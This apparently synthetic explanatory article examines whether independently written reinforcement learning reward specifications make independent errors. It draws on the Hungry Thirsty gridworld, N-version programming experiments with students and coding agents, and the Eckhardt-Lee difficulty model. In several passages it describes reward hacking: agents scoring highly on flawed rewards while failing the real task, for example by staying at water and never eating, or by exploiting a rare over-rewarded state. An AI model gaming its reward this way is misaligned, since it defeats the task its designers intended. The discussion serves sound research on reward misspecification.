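# Whether independently written reward specifications make independent errors

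## What does it mean for two reward specifications to err independently?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Often a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards.

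The reward function is the rule that turns states and actions into rewards. Someone has to supply it, and it is the agent's only source of information about what the task is. Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player wants. Few tasks outside board games can be specified this cleanly. A reward specification (a reward function, or a rubric or test that does the same job) can fail to express the task its writer had in mind. Van Roy's example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. An agent that scores highly on a flawed specification while doing badly at the real task is reward hacking.

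One possible safeguard against errors in a reward specification is to have several people write rewards for the same task without talking to each other, then train the agent on a combination of their rewards. If their mistakes are unrelated, most of the writers should get right what any one of them gets wrong. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what "mistake" and "unrelated" mean, and both are easier to define for a concrete task.

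### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) adapted it and asked 30 experts to write rewards for it. In the adapted version, the agent lives for 200 time steps on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares, with walls that block some moves. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one training run to the next. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

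The task metric, the true measure of success, is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not count towards it directly. The best policy is to shuttle between the water and the food, drinking when thirsty and then eating until thirst returns.

Every reward function in the study consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when hungry but not thirsty, c when thirsty but not hungry, and d when neither. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Writers seldom use the metric alone, because a learner that gets no reward until its first meal may take a long time to find one, so they add hints such as some credit for drinking. These hints can help. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions, and the best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent is not thirsty. But the useful range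 was narrow. Performance peaked when the gap between b and a was 0.04, and functions that rewarded not being thirsty too strongly kept the agent from eating often enough.

### Where an error can sit

Comparing the numbers in two reward functions is a poor way to find errors. The functions [0, 0, 1, 1] and [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] differ in all four numbers, and Booth and colleagues found the second to be the best of 5,196 candidates for one setting of a standard learning algorithm. But the second is just the first multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Over 200 steps, an agent that goes M steps without hunger collects M under the first function and 0.55M − 10 under the second. The same behaviour maximises both totals, so two writers who submitted these functions would not have disagreed about what the agent should do.

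Errors can occur at three levels: in the writer's reasoning, in how the reward ranks behaviours, and in the trained policy.

An error in the reasoning is a fault. One expert in the Booth study reasoned aloud that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst. That expert submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] (the thirst-penalty reward). Another expert submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] (the water-bonus reward), which barely penalizes thirst but gives half a point for every step spent hungry but not thirsty.

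These rewards can be compared in an example where food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that leaves the water has a 0.9⁹ chance, about 39%, of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty. If it gets there, it eats about ten times on average before it has to go back. Over 200 steps, an agent that shuttles between them spends roughly 45 steps not hungry, 75 hungry but not thirsty, and 80 both hungry and thirsty. An agent can instead stand at the water and drink for the whole episode. The totals below treat that agent as never thirsty and ignore the few steps on which the shuttling agent is thirsty but not hungry.

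| Reward [a, b, c, d] | Total for shuttling | Total for staying at the water |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric | 45 | 0 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 14.75 | −10 |
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], thirst penalty | −12.5 | 60 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], water bonus | 78.5 | 100 |

Both experts' rewards lead to the same useless policy, in which the agent drinks and never eats, but the faults behind it are different. Setting b to zero would repair the water-bonus reward, since shuttling would then total 41 against 0 for staying. It would not repair the thirst-penalty reward, where shuttling would still total −35 because the penalty for walking back thirsty exceeds the reward from the meals. An observer who saw only the two trained agents could easily conclude that their designers had made the same mistake.

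The water bonus is one case of a more general fault, rewarding a stepping stone as if it were the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study this fault in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their three-state example, the goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it sends the agent back to a starting state that takes a long time to leave. Each step on the stepping stone along the way gives a reward of −1. If a writer credits the stepping stone with just M/20, the best policy under that reward is to stay on it forever, which earns the lowest true reward possible. This happens when the agent cannot visit the goal often and can linger on the stepping stone, as is the case with water in a far corner.

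The table also shows a ranking error, since both faulty rewards put shuttling below staying while the task metric puts it above. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) measure such errors with a coefficient based on Kendall's tau. It compares how the written reward and the true reward rank 500 recorded runs from the same start, with +1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A reward can score lower on this measure without harm if it misorders only behaviours that are all bad. The top of the ranking matters most, and a specification is valid if the best policy under it scores as well on the task metric as any policy could.

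Whether a reward is valid can depend on where food and water are placed. When they are only three steps apart, shuttling between them under the water-bonus reward earns a total of about 125, which is more than staying put earns. Booth and colleagues saw the same pattern when they computed optimal policies. They found that this reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners and invalid when they are in opposite ones. The fault is present in every placement, but it produces a failure, meaning a wrong result, only in some.

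A good specification can still produce a bad learned policy. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which is valid at least in the easy placements. With the learning algorithm DDQN, the agents averaged a total of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 per episode. With A2C, another common algorithm, they averaged 107 in total over all 5,000 episodes. So if two people's rewards both produce agents that perform very badly under A2C, the shared cause may be A2C. A fair test of whether writers err together has to compute the best policy for each reward directly, or at least try several algorithms.

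### Three meanings of independence

In the most everyday sense, two reward specifications are independent if their writers did not communicate. "Separate development" is a clearer name for this. An organiser can guarantee it by keeping the writers apart.

Failure independence is a statistical property of what they produce. Let A be the event that one specification fails on a randomly chosen case, and B the event that another one does. The failures are independent if

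P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

or in other words, if learning that one specification has failed leaves the probability that the other fails unchanged. Hungry Thirsty has 12 possible placements of food and water. Suppose that one reward fails on four of them and another on three. Independence then requires a joint failure probability of 4/12 × 3/12 = 1/12, which is exactly one shared placement. If the three failures of one reward all fall among the four of the other, the joint probability is 3/12, three times as high, and a second opinion helps on only one of the four placements where the first reward fails. This second situation is easy to imagine, since a long walk between food and water makes the task less forgiving for every writer.

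Errors that merely differ are not necessarily independent, though people also call them that. The thirst-penalty and water-bonus rewards contain different numbers and different faults, but both fail when food and water are in opposite corners. If two rewards never fail on the same placement, their joint failure probability is zero. Their failures are not independent either, because a failure of one guarantees that the other works. As a safeguard, this is better than independence, and a designer might aim for it.

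Some authors write "uncorrelated" instead of "independent". For two yes-or-no events, the terms are equivalent. With three or more specifications, every pair can be uncorrelated while the whole group still fails together more often than the product of their individual failure rates.

Writing two specifications separately guarantees none of these properties. Two people who never meet may have taken the same course, read the same ambiguous task description, and made mistakes on the same hard case.

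### The proposal to combine separately written rewards

Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale of Federation University Australia and Richard Dazeley of Deakin University want to guard against reward misspecification by having several practitioners separately write reward functions for the same task. Each would work from a description of the task, and the agent would receive all the rewards at once, as a list with one entry per writer. The plan appears in *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, an undated application on the funding website Manifund, evidently from before mid-2025.

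Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies how agents can learn from such a list. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a utility function turns the list of accumulated totals into a single number, so that the agent can compare policies. The proposal's candidate utility functions include the mean, the median and the minimum over all writers. The experiments would use a task metric hidden during training to compare an agent trained on the combined reward with agents trained on each writer's reward alone. The team planned to begin with the Hungry Thirsty rewards that Booth and colleagues had collected, then recruit about 100 online participants to write rewards for a harder task and also try rewards written by language models.

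Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley hypothesize that "independently specified rewards will result in largely uncorrelated errors". They model this on a software engineering practice that they trace to NASA in the late 1980s, in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job and engineers compared the outputs to catch mistakes. They reason that if people derive solutions independently, the errors in those solutions will be independent too. Their whole scheme depends on this step, but they give no argument for moving from the procedural meaning of "independent" to the statistical one.

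They list two possibilities among the main ways the project could fail: the writers' errors could be strongly correlated, or there could be no errors to correct. They judge both very unlikely and cite Booth and colleagues. That study does show that experts often write faulty rewards, so a lack of errors is not a concern. But its results suggest that the errors are correlated. Of the 30 experts' rewards, 25 were valid with food and water in adjacent corners but only 14 with the two in opposite corners, so the failures occurred largely on the same hard placements. The study also describes a habit of reasoning that most of the experts shared.

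The other risk on their list is technical: the team might find no suitable utility function, or the algorithms might not learn well with it. Vamplew and colleagues themselves noted in 2024 that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most work considers between two and four. One objective per writer would quickly exceed that number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes a further requirement for utility functions such as the minimum. To protect whichever total is lowest, the agent has to track the rewards it has collected so far, so it still needs the reward signals, or a learned substitute for them, after training. This is easy in a gridworld, but a robot whose rewards depend on laboratory sensors could not easily do it in someone's kitchen.

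There is no public sign that anyone funded the project. In May 2026, Vamplew's Manifund profile listed it as his only project there, with a balance of zero and no pending offers. This suggests it was not funded, though the balance could also be zero because the money was withdrawn. The group received 83,000 US dollars from the charity Founders Pledge in February 2024, but for other work on multi-objective learning and safety. As of December 2026, no results from the proposed experiments had been found, and the 2026 paper by Vamplew and Foale does not test separately written rewards.

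## What did experiments with independently written programs find?

Software engineers assumed that separately written programs would have unrelated errors long before anyone applied this assumption to rewards, and some of them tested it. The assumption underlies N-version programming, which L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. N teams each write a program for the same specification without consulting one another. All N programs, or versions, then run on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. With only two versions, a disagreement leaves no majority but still signals a problem. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways also used two separately written programs around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

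The case for voting is a short calculation. Suppose that each of three programs fails on a fraction p of inputs. A two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two programs fail together, and if the failures are independent this has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a million, which is over 300 times better than one program alone. If the three programs always fail on the same inputs, the vote is no better than one program. Real programs fall somewhere between these two cases, and only an experiment can show where.

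### The 1986 experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine ran the first experiment designed to test for independence, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, 9 at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points from a simulated radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

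Knight and Leveson took care to remove avoidable causes of shared error. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment elsewhere had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email, so that a chance remark could not give anyone a hint. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program then had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

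The 27 programs then ran on one million random cases. Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program, and counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure. Six programs never failed. The other 21 were each right on more than 99% of cases, and the worst of them failed 9,656 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed.

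Some coincident failures would happen by chance, so the question is how many. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the individual programs. If they fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

where each term replaces one program's chance of success with its chance of failure. The probability of a coincident failure is whatever remains, 1 − P₀ − P₁, and multiplying it by a million gives the expected count.

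Because the failure rates are small, the remainder is close to the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ over all pairs of programs. The 27 rates add up to 0.018962, which squared is 0.00035956. Subtracting the sum of the squared rates, 0.00010421, and halving the result gives 0.00012767, or about 128 cases in a million. The exact formula gives 127, because the sum over pairs counts a case several times when more than two programs fail on it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, also gives 127. Knight and Leveson do not print an expected count, but their test statistic implies a count of about 126.

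That statistic, z, measures how far the observed count lies from the expected one in standard deviations. The standard deviation here is about 11.2, the square root of 126, so 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations above the expected count. Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% level. The cases in which three or more programs failed are even harder to attribute to chance. With these failure rates, independent programs would produce about one such case in two million, but the experiment produced 704 in one million.

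Coincident failures were common between the two universities as well as within them, so bad habits learned at the same university can't fully explain them. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.3 cases. Every shared fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. However, the dependence varied between programs. Program 24 failed 260 times but never on the same case as a Virginia program, and programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected by chance.

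### The faults behind the coincident failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half involved two or more programs. They explain two of the shared faults in detail.

In the first, programmers had to compare angles and compared their cosines instead. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the specification required a comparison function with limited precision, and near zero the cosine barely changes with the angle. For example, the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians are 0.9999995 and 0.999998, which a comparison to five digits would treat as equal even though one angle is twice the other. Four of the 27 programmers made this mistake, and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs.

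The second fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times because of it, and another failed 37 times. The first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

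Programs that shared a fault did not always fail together. The cosine mistake was in four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. A later study of the same programs, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), found logical errors that looked unrelated but still produced correlated failures. It concluded that some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution. For example, three points on a line could expose a mistake about angles in one program and, in another, a mistake about the circle through three points, which does not exist when the points are in line. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which analysed 20 programs from another experiment, also concluded that both related and unrelated errors can cause coincident failures. Checking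 separately written work for repeated mistakes will therefore miss some of the dependence.

Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for the large share of common faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, an idea that later theory expresses as a difficulty function. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. The other possibility is that compilers and tests catch one-off slips but miss the misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing improves each program but leaves the remaining errors more alike.

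### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph spent several years criticizing the experiment. Avizienis had argued in 1985 that separately written versions are "not likely to contain the same errors", and the reward proposal on Manifund uses the same reasoning four decades later. About five years after their results first appeared, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

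One objection was that other experiments had produced different results. In a UCLA study of six programs written in six programming languages, Avizienis and Lyu reported only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance, and one more among five faults found in later testing. Knight and Leveson replied that these are counts of identical faults. A voter compares outputs, and different faults can still cause failures on the same input. Nobody had published the UCLA programs' failure rates or tested whether their failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of the critics, ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

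The programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 0.6% in the NASA experiment and 27% in one of Kelly's, although Kelly may have picked difficult cases. This low failure rate counts against the critics' further complaint that the programs were the product of a casual process and "classroom programmers", checked by only 200 test cases. Those cases were an entry requirement, in addition to the students' own testing. Experience did not obviously help, since one participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a student who had none.

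Avizienis and Lyu further argued that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for diversity, while their own had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which would make the programs more alike. Joseph objected that when versions vote, a majority of wrong versions does harm only if they agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce a correct answer when it needs one has failed anyway. They also reported that a recount that voted on each of the 241 results separately gave the same outcome.

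Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on the question they tested, since their critics never presented a statistical test showing independence. It is less clear whether a stricter development process would have reduced the coincident failures, because neither side had a controlled comparison of processes on the same problem. Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes to the development environment would make little difference. The disagreement continued after this exchange. According to the survey *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), Lyu, Huang, Sze and Cai studied a large number of independently developed versions in 2003 and supported the independence assumption.

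Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Aviation regulators in the United States, for instance, allow at most about one critical failure in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, whereas Knight and Leveson estimated that their million test cases corresponded to about 20 years of operation.

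### How much voting helped anyway

Dependent failures make voting less useful, but it can still help. Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, used Knight and Leveson's counts to calculate how well three-program systems would have done. The 27 programs form 2,925 possible trios, and a trio fails on a case if at least two of its members do. If two of the 27 programs fail on a case, 25 trios fail on it, and if eight programs fail, 588 trios do. Averaged over all trios, the vote fails on 37 cases in a million, compared with 700 for a single program, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 19.

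If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average trio would have failed on about 1.1 cases in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program. The results partly support both sides of the dispute. Using three programs removed most of the failures, but an engineer who had certified the system by assuming independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

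Lee and Eckhardt's report, which the reward proposal cites as a precedent, does not support the proposal's assumption of independent errors. The report is about how precisely one can estimate failure probabilities by testing a set of programs. Lee and Eckhardt chose a model that allows dependent failures, and they note that assuming independence leads to substantially different estimates. They found that tests can measure the average failure rate of a given set of programs quite precisely, but warned that this precision would not extend to programs by other people, and that repeating the experiment with new programmers could change the estimates considerably. The report is a good source for the benefit of voting, but its evidence on independence is Knight and Leveson's data, which are evidence against it.

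### Coding agents and language models

The main practical objection to N-version programming was always the cost of writing the same program several times. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and in 2026 two groups published new tests of whether separately written versions make independent errors.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They combined five coding tools with 23 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. In a further million cases, 27 of the 48 never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. They counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.2). They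 also report that 24 programs failed in the 1986 experiment, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.

The excess of 3.7 times is misleadingly mild next to the tenfold excess of 1986, because the failures of a program that fails very often will coincide with those of the others by chance. The worst program alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. When Ron and colleagues analysed the three programming languages separately, the observed count was between 17 and 155 times the expected one. Shape of Code's figures for the individual languages differ somewhat from theirs but show a similarly large excess.

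Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The main cause of failure was that many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has radius 1, but the circle through all three has radius 5.05. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 2. Changing the model, the tool or the programming language often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

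A smaller group of failures resembles the cosine mistake of 1986. Some Gemini programs compared an angle's complement, rather than the angle itself, with a threshold. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the limited-precision comparison. Ron and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their students' shared faults came from the wording. The circle mistake does not look like a wording problem either, since finding the circle that passes through three points is different from checking whether they fit inside a circle.

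Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio of the 48 programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful with coding agents. The table compares their averages with those from 1986. The last row shows the results expected if programs with the same failure rates failed independently.

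| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures per million, single program | 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Failures per million, vote of three if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better individually, but voting reduced their failures by a factor of only 3, instead of 19. The published counts suggest that shared failures are the reason, since they fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on another ten. Any trio with at least two of those 18 programs would then fail on all 419 inputs despite the vote, and almost a third of all trios fit that description. Much of the improvement from voting comes from outvoting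 the worst program, which accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures per program. Without it, the average would be 173, not far above the 131 for a vote of three.

One old missile-defence exercise is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They chose moderately difficult problems, because problems that every model solves, or none does, reveal little about shared errors. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and applied a pairwise version of Knight and Leveson's test to the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such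 as inputs of the maximum allowed size, 72% did.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers. They call a program or a vote correct if it passes every test for a problem. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members).

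A value of 1 means that voting gained as much as it would with independent failures, and 0 means that it gained nothing. Votes among three programs scored 0.43, and votes among five scored 0.44. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. When all the programs came from the same model, effectiveness dropped to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped.

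The choice of models mattered more. The most effective pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. No combination beat the best single model, so a user who knew which model that was had no reason to add others. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available at the time. The stronger models tested shared fewer failures with other models, but several programs from the same strong model still failed together.

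Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed in different ways could share the same flaw. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of checking the layout.

### From programs to rewards

These experiments give reason to doubt the reward proposal's central assumption. The students in the 1986 experiment worked separately, at universities thousands of kilometres apart, from a specification that others had already debugged. Their programs still failed on the same inputs, largely because they all found the same parts of the problem hard. Reward writers also face hard cases, such as the far corners of Hungry Thirsty, and working separately does not make those cases easier. The experiments also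 give some reason for optimism, because a vote can remove most failures even when the programs' errors are clearly not independent.

It is much less certain how far the numerical results apply to reward specifications. In the software experiments, every input had one correct answer, which a reference program supplied. The reward in a single state has no single correct value, because reward functions with different values can lead to the same behaviour. A voter can compare 241 true-or-false results one by one, but comparing rewards first requires a definition of agreement.

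Without a known right answer, it is also hard to screen out bad reward specifications. Knight and Leveson admitted only programs that had passed 200 test cases, so their vote combined programs that were each right more than 99% of the time. A designer who could check rewards this thoroughly against the task metric would have little need for several writers. In the opposite-corner placements, Booth and colleagues' experts failed at a rate of 16 in 30. At that rate, taking a majority vote of three raises the probability of failure from 53% to 55%, even if the failures are independent.

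Programmers also receive a specification, whereas a reward writer has to produce one. Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence because their precision leaves little room for the misunderstandings that arise in real projects. A vague brief could lead every writer to fill a gap with the same convenient assumption, or it could lead them to fill it in different ways, which would make their errors less alike. Experiments that deliberately removed ambiguity cannot show which effect is stronger. The closer parallel is the few software experiments that used several versions of the specification itself.

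Finally, these experiments used random test cases, so rare faults caused few failures. The forgotten 180-degree case made one program fail on 37 inputs in a million. But a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. If a combined reward were too high in an equally rare situation, an agent that discovered it and could get back there would have a strong incentive to return.

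## Why does separate work not guarantee independent failures?

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the missile-defence problem were harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already built a mathematical model on this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their proof, which relies on nothing specific to software, shows that programs written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally difficult.

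### Two random draws

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both the case and the program are chosen at random. A case x, such as an input to a program, comes up with probability Q(x). Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as drawing one at random from the population of all programs that people might write for a given specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the fraction of this population that fails on case x. If θ(x) = 0.2, one programmer in five would write a program that fails on x.

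Separate development corresponds to two draws that do not influence each other. On a fixed case x, each program fails with probability θ(x), whatever the other one does, so

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

For any one case, the failures are therefore independent. But nobody knows in advance which case will come up. The overall probability is the average over cases, written E:

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²].

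A single program fails with probability E[θ], so independence would require a joint probability of E[θ]². The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between cases, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². It follows that

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ has the same value on every case that can come up.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Suppose that each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and that chance decides which condition applies to both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The difference arises because the coins share an unobserved condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

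In the same way, one program's failure is evidence that the case is hard. Dividing the joint probability by E[θ] gives

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ],

which is higher than E[θ] whenever difficulty varies. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in good weather, so if one program fails, the aircraft is more likely to be in a situation that defeats the other program too.

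### An example with five cases

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the model with an invented problem that has five cases and four possible programs. Programmers produce the programs P1 to P4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The difficulty of a case is the total probability of the programs that fail on it.

| Case | Frequency Q | Programs that fail | Difficulty θ | Q × θ | Q × θ² |
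|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | P1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | P2, P3 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | P1, P2, P3 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | P4 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and two programs fail together with probability 0.0037. If their failures were independent, the joint probability would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, which is about 110 times smaller. When one program fails, the other also fails with probability 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures.

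Most of this factor of 110 comes from the easy case, case 1. If case 1 never came up and the other four kept their relative frequencies, a single program would fail with probability 0.58, and both programs in a pair would fail with probability 0.37. Independence would predict 0.34, so the excess would shrink to 10%. The programs and the difficulties of the four hard cases would not have changed, so a statement about how dependent two products are means little unless it specifies the set of cases.

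Failures can be strongly dependent even when no single input makes most programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee described a hypothetical population in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. The average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. A majority vote would need 17 programs from this population to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

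A vote can do harm on cases where most products fail, as with the experts' rewards for opposite corners in Hungry Thirsty. In the five-case example, these are cases 3 and 4. Averaged over all five cases, a vote of three programs fails with probability 0.0063, slightly more than the 0.0058 for a single program, so a low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that voting will help. As voters are added, the failure rate would approach 0.0085, the combined frequency of cases 3 and 4.

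### Translating the model to rewards

To apply the model to reward specifications, each of its terms needs a counterpart. There are two natural ways to define a case.

| Term in the model | If a case is an environment layout | If a case is a pair of behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Case x | One placement of food and water | Two recorded runs to rank |
| Product | A reward function | A reward function |
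| Failure | The best policy under the reward falls short on the task metric | The reward ranks the worse run higher |
| Q(x) | How often the placement comes up | How often the pair matters |
| θ(x) | Share of writers whose reward is invalid there | Share of writers whose reward misranks the pair |

When the model is applied to rewards, the population is all the reward functions that people might write from a given brief, each weighted by how likely it is to be written. Much of the model carries over without difficulty. For example, a reward that misranks one pair of behaviours will probably misrank similar pairs, but the proof still holds because the model makes no assumption about how one reward's failures relate to each other across cases.

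The assumption that the two draws are separate needs checking. An influence violates it if it reaches both members of a pair but differs between pairs. For example, if an organiser answers two writers' questions with the same mistake, their rewards may fail together even more often than θ(x)² on the affected cases. A habit that many writers share, perhaps from the same textbook, does not violate the assumption, because it raises θ on the cases where it misleads people, and the variance term accounts for that.

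The harder problem is that Eckhardt and Lee assume inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution Q that does not depend on the programs under test. A reinforcement learning agent breaks this assumption because its reward influences which situations it meets. Each pair of reward functions would lead the agent to a different distribution of cases. The formula Σ Q(x) θ(x)² uses one distribution for every pair, so it no longer gives the joint failure rate.

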